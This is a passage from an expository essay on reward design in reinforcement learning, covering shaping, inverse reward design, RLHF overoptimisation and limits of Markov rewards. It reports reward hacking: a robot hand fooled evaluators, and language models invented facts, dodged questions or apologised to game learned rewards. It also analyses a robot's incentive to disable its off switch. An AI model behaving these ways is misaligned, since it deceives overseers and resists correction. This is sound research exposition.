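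Parr mentions that people sometimes leave the discount out of the formula and use the plain change in potential as the reward. That breaks the cancellation too. At a discount rate of 0.9, the cyclist's lap would earn 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about 0.36, because the gains come before the losses. Going round in circles would again earn more than standing still, though here riding towards the goal would earn the most.

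### The same knowledge in a different place

Four years after the theorem, Wiewiora found that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing a learner's initial estimates of return. The result concerns algorithms, such as Q-learning and Sarsa, that store an estimated return, or Q-value, for each action in each state. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward, and another doesn't but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both have the same experiences, they make exactly the same corrections to their estimates.

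One step of the cyclist's ride shows why. Suppose the rider moves from distance 10 to distance 9, the task itself gives no reward, and there is no discounting. The shaped learner, whose estimates all started at zero, receives a shaping reward of 1, so its estimate for distance 10 was too low by 1. The other learner started with estimates of −10 and −9 for the two distances. It receives no reward, but its estimate for distance 9 is 1 higher than its estimate for distance 10, so the latter was also too low by 1.

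From then on, the two learners' Q-values differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action in that state. Nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the two learners behave identically. For tasks with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora advised setting the starting values and leaving the reward unchanged. Where states vary continuously, as a bicycle's lean does, shaping may still be more convenient.

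In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise putting such knowledge into the agent's first estimates and not into the reward. (In a footnote, they list the initial policy as another suitable place.) A potential-based reward is consistent with this advice, even though it changes the reward, because it has the same effect as a first estimate, which experience can correct.

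The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but the equivalence shows that a badly chosen potential can still ruin a training run in practice, because a bad first estimate can waste a great deal of time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal, which showed that if the agent's starting values are too low, the number of steps it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

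Accounts differ on how much the theorem changed what designers do. Parr, in a set of slides, calls it a nice example of theory informing practice and says that everybody changed how they did shaping after the paper. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping rewards without the guarantee. In its own tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, which may help explain why. They were, however, much less sensitive to how large the designer made them, as one would expect from the theorem.

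### Shaping a reward that was wrong to begin with

The repair was possible because the original rewards, for arriving in the cyclist's case and for scoring in the soccer player's, were already good. Their only defect was that the agents hardly ever received them. Under the theorem, the designer's additions leave the optimal policy of the original reward unchanged, so any loophole in that reward remains.

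The can-collecting robot from the first section shows this. Without a penalty for rescues, its best action on a low battery was to keep searching, which was worth 14.5, against 13.95 for recharging. Suppose Alice notices the flat batteries and tries to discourage them with a potential of 5 for a high battery and 0 for a low one. Recharging then gives an immediate reward of 4.5, while searching on a low battery gives only 3.25 on average, including the reward for cans. But the robot loses the bonus when its battery runs down again, and a rescue earns the same bonus as a recharge. Over the long run, searching is still worth 14.5 and recharging 13.95, and no other choice of potentials would close the gap.

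A plain bonus of more than 0.55 for recharging, with no offsetting deduction, would change the robot's behaviour. This addition is unsafe by the theorem's standard because it changes the optimal policy, which is what Alice needs to do. The theorem cannot show that she needs this change, because it assumes that the reward she first wrote defines what she wants.

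## The view that specifying the reward is a research problem

Some researchers treat the reward Alice wrote as an imperfect report of what she wants, not a definition of it. They expect imperfect reports from everybody who writes rewards, including experts, and later studies measured how often experts go wrong. If these researchers are right, an algorithm that works only with a perfect reward is an incomplete method, and the field should supply the missing part. Learning algorithms already estimate the probabilities of events in an office from experience, so nobody blames a designer who can't list them all. On this view, designers need the same kind of help with the reward.

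Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the difficulty with motorway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward must assign each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. They added that the goal may be easy to state in English, for instance as "personal happiness", but very hard to compute from the positions of cars.

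### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee-fetching agent, has made the broadest version of this case. In most of artificial intelligence, people choose a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model and concludes that it is a mistake "despite all its achievements".

Russell traces the mistake to the definition of intelligence. We call people intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, which is reasonable because the objectives are their own. But a machine's objective is somebody's attempt to write down what people want. Russell argues that when there is a significant chance the attempt is wrong, deploying a machine that pursues that objective regardless is irrational, and that more capable machines make the consequences worse. He accepts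 fixed objectives for artificial games such as Go.

Russell proposes instead that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while starting out uncertain what they are. It learns about them from what people do, including their choices, commands and requests. He is surprised that the field did not adopt this idea earlier. In the 1980s, researchers accepted that a machine might be unsure about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they kept assuming it knew the objective perfectly.

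This uncertainty can give the robot a reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that fetching coffee is worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth −5. If the robot disables the switch and fetches the coffee, the average value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case is true and will stop the robot only when fetching coffee would do harm, the average value is 0.9. In Russell's earlier example, the agent did better by disabling the human.

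The result depends on how the owner behaves. If the owner switched the robot off at random half the time, the robot would earn only 0.2 by leaving the switch alone and would do better to disable it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formalised in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of finding a reward that would make an expert's behaviour optimal.

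Very different rewards can fit the same behavior, as the can-collecting robot illustrates. Suppose an observer watches an expert run the robot, searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, and knows everything about the office except the penalty for a rescue. The expert's policy is optimal for any penalty above about 0.76, so penalties of 1, 3 and 300 fit equally well. If the observer doesn't know the reward for cans either, a reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. An algorithm that looked only for a fit could return this all-zero reward, under which no action would be better than any other for a new robot.

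Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from worse ones. This rule excludes the all-zero reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

Watching the expert in a different environment adds evidence. Suppose that in a second office, searching on a low battery runs it flat only one time in ten, and the other numbers are unchanged. Recharging is the best choice there only if the penalty is above about 6.8, so an expert who searches there but recharges in the old office must have a penalty between 0.76 and 6.8. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can freely choose how the environment works needs only a small number of such experiments to find any reward that isn't constant, except for its scale and any constant bonus it includes.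 Neither of these affects behaviour in their setting. The proof assumes that the expert always acts optimally.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy an expert without determining which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. The return is then a sum of each feature's discounted total, with the same weights, so a learner whose totals match the expert's gets the same return whatever the weights are.

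Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then finds the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. One of them demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced the character of all five. For a style that involved hitting as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a weight of about +0.23, compared with about −0.08 for careful driving.

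So the method can learn a goal that nobody wrote down. But Abbeel and Ng still chose the features by hand, and the method cannot learn a preference about anything they left out.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer's choice of reward is also evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. It appeared a year after several papers had named reward hacking and related failures as research problems. In its example, a designer, also called Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, but the robot then meets lava, which she never thought about.

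A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot ask which intended rewards would have led a reasonable designer to write this one for those test maps. They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it works well there:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the expected return, measured by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the test maps. The number β (beta) is how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one of the best available rewards. To turn the right-hand side into a probability, the robot divides it by the sum of the same expression over all the rewards she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief:

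P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

An example with invented numbers shows how this treats grass and lava differently. Let β = 1, and let the test map have a dirt route and a shorter grass route. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot down the dirt route or one that sends it down the grass route. The dirt route is worth 8 to her, and the grass route is worth 5 if she dislikes grass or 10 if she doesn't mind it. She writes the reward for the dirt route.

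- If she dislikes grass, the probability of her writing it is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), or about 0.95.
- If she doesn't mind grass, it is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰), or about 0.12.

A robot that started with even odds is now 89% sure that she dislikes grass.

Now suppose the robot also began with even odds that crossing lava adds 50 to a route's value or subtracts 50. Neither route on the test map has any lava, so each route's value to Alice is the same in either case. She is therefore equally likely to have written the same reward, and the odds stay even. Her written reward gives lava a value of zero, but the robot learns nothing from that zero because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

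The robot then arrives at a map where the direct route crosses lava:

| Route | As written | If lava adds 50 | If lava costs 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 10 | 60 | −40 | 10 | −40 |
| Around it | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't stop the robot from taking the direct route, because that route's average value across the possible rewards is the same as its value under the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of the rewards it still treats as possible, so it goes around.

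In simulated maps, their agent entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This was still true when the agent had no lava detector and observed each type of terrain only as a pattern of 50 numbers. Avoiding lava was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that had only the categories dirt, grass and target, since it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

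They also tested a simple loophole. Two sensors agreed about the terrain during training, but on the new maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal agent could go to the lava, while the uncertain agent went to the target that both sensors identified.

The drawback of this caution is that the same agent would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was valuable, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer about cases like this. A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), proposed a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as evidence about the one they intended. This reduced the designers' burden and gave better results.

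### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate or describe but easy to recognise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this fact to train agents without a written reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns a reward that predicts these choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. The person then compares clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the process repeats.

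The link between rewards and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total learned rewards for the two clips. If they are equal, the model predicts an even split. A clip whose total is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose total is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a clip with a much lower total has at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

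OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. This is only one task, but it supports the claim that people can often judge behaviour better than they can specify it.

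The same announcement describes a new kind of loophole. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the learned reward reflected their approval. After someone noticed the trick, OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

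### Agents exploit learned rewards too

Developers now train language models this way, using comparisons between written answers instead of video clips. A learned reward is an estimate, and searching for high scores also leads an agent towards places where the estimate is too high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this as a shift in the data. A reward model may predict well on the kinds of answers it learned from, but training pushes the policy towards different answers, where the reward model's predictions may be poor.

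The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model on its judgements, and optimised a policy against the second. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. The pattern was regular enough for them to predict the peak from the size of the learned reward model.

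The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work has found the problem across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement in a learned reward is real. They trained small language models and compared the gain in learned reward with the gain in scores from two larger "gold" models. If the learned reward rises by 2 units and the gold score by 1, half the gain is unsupported. At the end of their runs, between 41% and 66% of the gain was unsupported. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to a standard penalty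 for moving too far from the starting model.

The policies learned different behaviours depending on the reward model. One reward model, built on Qwen, gave higher scores to confident details. Policies trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, although the rate was already 83% to 95% before this training. Another reward model, built on Llama, gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained on the Llama-based model left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21% before training, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

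Two remedies help, though neither removes the problem. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of answers against the gold score and penalised unsupported reward. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the win rate of the resulting answers by about 4 percentage points.

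More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the policy may move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. If this relationship held exactly and the distance were unlimited, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

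### Whether the error has only moved

A defender of the designer's-error view can reply that somebody still has to get a specification right, because these methods replace a description of the task with assumptions about people. Abbeel and Ng had to assume that their features covered what a driver cares about, and Christiano and colleagues had to assume a formula for how people choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of Alice's mistakes leaves out systematic biases, and that their method cannot work well unless the robot's initial candidate rewards include one close to the intended reward.

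In Russell's example, a machine that wrongly assumes people are perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost at chess wanted to lose, when they had actually made a mistake. Observing more of their behaviour would not correct the error, because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both a person's goal and how skilfully they pursue it. A player who always makes the best move for winning behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and always makes the worst move for losing.

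Russell lists this work among the open problems of his programme. His side can still answer that the move is worth making. A rescue penalty is useful for one robot in one office, whereas Christiano and colleagues used the same formula for simulated robots and Atari games, so improving it would help with every task. Researchers can also test the formula by holding back some comparisons and checking whether the learned reward predicts them. In the case of the robot hand, though, a reward that perfectly predicted the fooled evaluators' choices would have passed this test.

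The gold-model experiments also weaken the reply. Gao and colleagues took their comparisons from a model, which had none of the human biases that a designer might misunderstand, and their policies still exploited the learned reward. A careful designer who is right about how her judges choose could therefore still end up with an exploitable reward that does not match her goal, because she had a limited number of comparisons.

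A designer would have less excuse if she ignored what is now known about the problem. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the policy's distance from its starting point grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once designers have guidance like this, pushing a policy far beyond what the data can support starts to look like an ordinary engineering mistake.

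## The view that some goals cannot be written as a single reward

Like the designer's-error view, most research on learned rewards assumes that a correct reward exists. Other researchers have challenged this assumption by looking for goals that no reward can express. If such goals exist, some bad outcomes do not result from anyone's mistake in writing the reward.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

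In 2021 Abel and colleagues asked whether a designer can turn every task into a Markov reward for an agent. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each type, they found a task that no Markov reward can express in a given environment.

Their simplest interesting case has two states that alternate whatever the agent does. For example, a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and either vacuums or dusts each time it enters a room. Alice wants it to vacuum one room and dust the other, and she doesn't mind which room gets which. She chooses four rewards: V and D for vacuuming and dusting the kitchen, and v and d for the hall. If the robot starts in the kitchen, each round earns the kitchen reward plus γ times the hall reward, with later rounds discounted more.

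| Policy | Acceptable? | Return per round |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen, dust the hall | Yes | V + γd |
| Dust the kitchen, vacuum the hall | Yes | D + γv |
| Vacuum both | No | V + γv |
| Dust both | No | D + γd |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to V + D + γ(v + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works at any discount rate. If Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones become optimal too.

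A more familiar task of this kind is to go all the way round a grid in either direction. Abel and colleagues explain that whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account.

They also found an efficient way to check any task in a finite environment. The method calculates how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to search for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies highest. It either finds one or shows that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so these results don't show how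 many practical goals are affected.

The cleaning example is weaker evidence against the designer's-error view than it first appears. Alice can pick one acceptable policy, such as vacuuming the kitchen and dusting the hall, and give a reward of 1 for each of those actions. An optimal robot will then do something she accepts. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for any policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal.

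Skalse and Abate think this test is too weak. Learners in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Alice's new reward doesn't do this. She would accept dusting the kitchen and vacuuming the hall, but that policy earns no reward and ranks below both of the policies she wanted to rule out.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, meaning complete sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Someone with such a goal prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, they always prefer the gamble over histories that the first policy produces.

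Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
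- **Independence.** If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.

A preference that meets these conditions assigns every history a number, called its utility. At each step, Alice can give Bob a reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. So four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the past, although computing it may require remembering everything that has happened.

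The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways things could go afterwards. Writing u for utility, the condition is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. A step can therefore shrink or eliminate the difference between two futures, but never reverse it. Alice's cleaning task breaks this condition. After the robot vacuums the kitchen, she wants it to dust the hall, and after it dusts the kitchen, she wants it to vacuum the hall. Whatever her preference about the hall on its own, at least one of these steps changes it in a way the condition forbids.

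Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal can be expressed as a Markov reward exactly when it meets all five conditions. A designer who writes a Markov reward therefore commits herself to all five, whether or not she has thought about them.

They treat an agent's own goals and a designer's goals separately. A designer's preferences and rewards concern what she observes, which may be more than the agent observes. For example, a designer named Alice might remember what a robot did in the kitchen even if its sensors show only the room it is in now. She could then reward it correctly, but the robot would need its own memory to work out what she was rewarding.

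A reward can match what the designer observes without matching what actually happened. The evaluators in the previous section approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, but their preferences about the images they saw may have been consistent.

### Budgets and averages

Goals with a constraint are a common challenge to the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues use one to show how independence can fail, and the following example, with invented numbers, shows the same thing. A delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average.

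| Plan | Deliveries per day | Energy per day | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 12 | No |
| C | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| A or C, on a coin toss | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| B or C, on a coin toss | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the budget, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. The independence axiom rules out this reversal.

The natural fix is to subtract a penalty p from the reward for each unit of energy used. Plan B's reward is then 10 − 12p and plan C's is −8p. If p is below 2.5, the robot does best by choosing B every day and going over budget. If p is above 2.5, it does best by choosing C and delivering nothing. At exactly 2.5 the two plans tie, so the coin toss the owner wants is optimal, but so is choosing B every day. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the general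 flaw, which is that even the ideal penalty only makes the right policy one of many optimal policies, some of which break the constraint.

Some goals about how an agent divides its time also can't be captured by a fixed reward. Suppose a guard robot should spend half its time in each of two rooms. A fixed reward that makes this optimal will normally make staying in one room just as good. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of such goals, which includes constrained problems and imitating an expert, has no fixed reward of the usual kind.

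Alice cannot solve this problem by choosing one acceptable policy and rewarding it. The robot has only these three plans and no memory, so if it follows a single fixed plan, it either exceeds the budget or makes fewer deliveries than it would with the coin toss.

### Risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate titled an early version of their work *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. In the later paper, they make the more limited claim that Markov rewards cannot express most of the tasks in three broad classes.

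In the first class, an agent has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes maximising whichever reward is lowest, meeting target levels for as many rewards as possible, or giving one reward strict priority over another.

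The second class involves risk. Someone might prefer 5 cans for sure to an even chance of 11 or none, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount rate of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return that matches such a utility of the original return across all possible histories. This is because if two rewards rank every history in the same order, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

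Their third class, which they call modal tasks, depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be told that it should always be *able* to return to where it started. It need not go back, but it must not drop into a pit it can't climb out of. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state from which the robot can't return. But except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments.

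Skalse and Abate consider the reward for a known environment unsatisfactory, because Alice would have to identify every dead end in advance, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to let an agent learn in an unknown environment. Their example is relevant to safety because much of the research on avoiding harmful side effects concerns keeping options open. They conclude that careful reward specification and shaping will not be enough in some situations, and designers will need other methods. Algorithms already exist for some tasks in each of the three classes.

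### Using several rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made a broader case against a single reward in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treated multi-objective methods as solutions for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues instead regard a list of rewards as the general case, because a single reward is a list with only one entry.

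They also point out that weighted sums miss some compromises. Suppose one cleaning plan scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the third plan always totals 4 and the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no weights will select the compromise. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a weaker one to single rewards in general. A user who needs some of both every day could reward the robot at the end of each day with the lower of its two scores, a single number that is highest for the compromise.

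Their biological argument is that animals have no single objective. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal feels hunger, thirst and pain, which work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even salt intake involves separate signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is sympathetic to such criticism, but concedes that having many drives does not by itself refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can include whatever makes hunger matter more today than yesterday. The paper attributes the difficulty to drives that set a minimum to meet instead of a quantity to maximise.

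Vamplew and colleagues add that, even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, using one would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. One way to avoid this risk is to rank the objectives. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. No finite penalty can express this preference. With a penalty of 1,000, a robot will accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster for one extra delivery worth 1, and a larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. The goal violates continuity, because no gamble involving the disaster is as good as a safe plan. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the goal needs two numbers, one for safety and one for the ordinary reward. The agent compares plans on safety first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties.

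Few people would want a robot that followed this rule strictly. Two plans rarely have exactly the same risk, so the robot would give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of a disaster by one in a billion. In a small, fully known environment, a large enough penalty also gives the same optimal policy as the strict rule, because there are only finitely many fixed policies and so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. The designer would have to know how small that difference is to set the penalty.

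In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues focus on completeness and independence. Some philosophers hold that happiness and justice are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This conflicts with completeness, because a single reward must either rank the two or treat them as equal. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance as well.

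Despite the title, the paper says that the reward hypothesis does not really deserve the name "dogma", since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it has led to much of the field's success. It recommends knowing which goals a reward cannot express and staying open to other ways of stating goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list many of these, including ranked rewards, constraints, logical formulas and small programs that produce rewards. They compare a reward to the wording of a sentence and the preference behind it to the meaning. On this view, Markov rewards are appealing partly because standard algorithms can optimize them efficiently.

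### Incoherent goals and missing memory

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer some counterexamples by rejecting the goal. This works best when the goal violates transitivity. If Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no policy can satisfy her, and someone could charge her a small fee for each swap until she is back where she began. People do have inconsistent preferences, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from what their goals are.

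The reply that such goals are incoherent is less convincing when they violate independence or completeness. A firm that wants to keep its average energy use within a budget has an ordinary goal that is easy to explain. Someone who cannot rank justice against happiness may be confused, or may be right that there is no ranking. Calling every such goal incoherent would save the hypothesis by changing what counts as a goal.

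Another defence of the reward hypothesis is that the agent's state leaves out something the reward depends on. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the task of visiting a coffee machine and then an office. Reaching the office deserves a reward only if the robot has already visited the machine, so its position alone cannot determine the reward. Adding whether the robot has the coffee to the state solves the problem. Researchers automate this with reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that they can express an ordering in a two-state loop that no Markov reward can.

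The cleaning robot needs to remember only its last action. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever it does the opposite of what it did in the previous room, so both acceptable policies are optimal and the other two are not. With memory, a reward can also express risk aversion. If the robot counts its cans and Alice wants to maximise the expected square root of the day's total, she can give a reward of 1 for the first can, about 0.41 for the second, about 0.32 for the third and so on. Without discounting, collecting 5 cans for certain then has an expected total reward of about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or none has about 1.66.

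Letting the robot remember the past doesn't restore independence, continuity or completeness, because those conditions already apply to whole histories. The energy budget limits an average over possible outcomes, and a record of past events doesn't contain that average. The owner could replace the budget with a monthly allowance and let the robot see how much is left. That would probably satisfy most firms, though it is a slightly different goal.

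Letting the state include the entire past also risks making the hypothesis true by definition, because the fifth condition then excludes nothing and any goal that meets the other four has a reward. But an agent that treats every history as a new state never sees the same state twice and has little chance of learning, so this defence is useful only when a small memory is enough.

### Testing the known loopholes

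The conference slides *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, quote the reward hypothesis, show examples of unforeseen behaviour and present constraints as an alternative. For most of the loopholes described so far, it is easy to name a single reward that expresses the intended goal, so a limit on what single rewards can express does not explain those loopholes.

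| Loophole | Intended goal | A reward that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist rides in circles | Reach a place without falling | A prize for arriving, a penalty for falling |
| Soccer player keeps touching the ball | Score goals | A reward for each goal |
| Chess program takes pieces and loses | Win | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Can-collecting robot runs its battery flat | Collect cans without needing rescue | Cans, minus a sufficient rescue penalty |
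| Robot hand only appears to grasp | Hold the object | A reward when the object is in its grip |

The cyclist's goal does not require memory, a budget or incomparable values, and the cyclist rode in circles only because of the bonus the designers added. In Abel and Ho's human version, a runner has a sound goal, to run a marathon in under four hours, but she rewards herself for beating yesterday's time and does not mind getting slower in between.

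The experiments with "gold" reward models provide even clearer evidence, because the intended goal in them was a single number. The exploits therefore cannot have arisen because the goal was impossible to write as a reward, and loopholes would remain even if every human goal met all five conditions.

The table's cases are a biased sample, because researchers prefer games and simple robot tasks, where success is easy to define. The goals of a household robot or a general assistant are more likely to involve incomparable values or a wish to keep options open. So the table supports the designer's-error premise for the best-known cases, but doesn't show that it holds for the systems people worry about most.

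When a goal cannot be expressed as a single reward, the designer may still have made a mistake other than choosing the wrong reward. No penalty per unit of energy would have made the delivery robot reliably keep to its budget, so its owner cannot be at fault for picking the wrong penalty. But the owner could have used an algorithm that accepts constraints, or let the robot see its remaining allowance. The designer chooses the environment as well as the reward, so leaving out a memory that the task obviously needs is also her error.

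Failures on modal tasks are harder to blame on Alice. She can list the dead ends in a house she has surveyed, but no fixed list covers every house the robot might enter. If the robot traps itself in a house she has never seen, better reward values would not in general have prevented it, and the fault lies in relying on a fixed reward there.

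## The view that the learning process shares the fault

Even if a single reward can express Alice's goal and she has written exactly that reward, her robot may fail to achieve the goal. A learner with a poor memory may do badly on a correct reward, and a good learner may come to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training. A very capable one might take over the machinery that computes the reward. Researchers who study these failures conclude that a correct reward is not enough. Defenders of the designer's-error view can answer that the designer also chose the algorithm, the training data and the sensors.

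### Rewards that suit the learner

Designers usually judge an agent by the same quantity they reward it for. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the reward from the designer's measure of success, which they called "fitness" because they had evolution in mind. They defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular learner the highest average fitness across a range of environments. To find it, they had an agent learn from each of many rewards and measured the resulting fitness.

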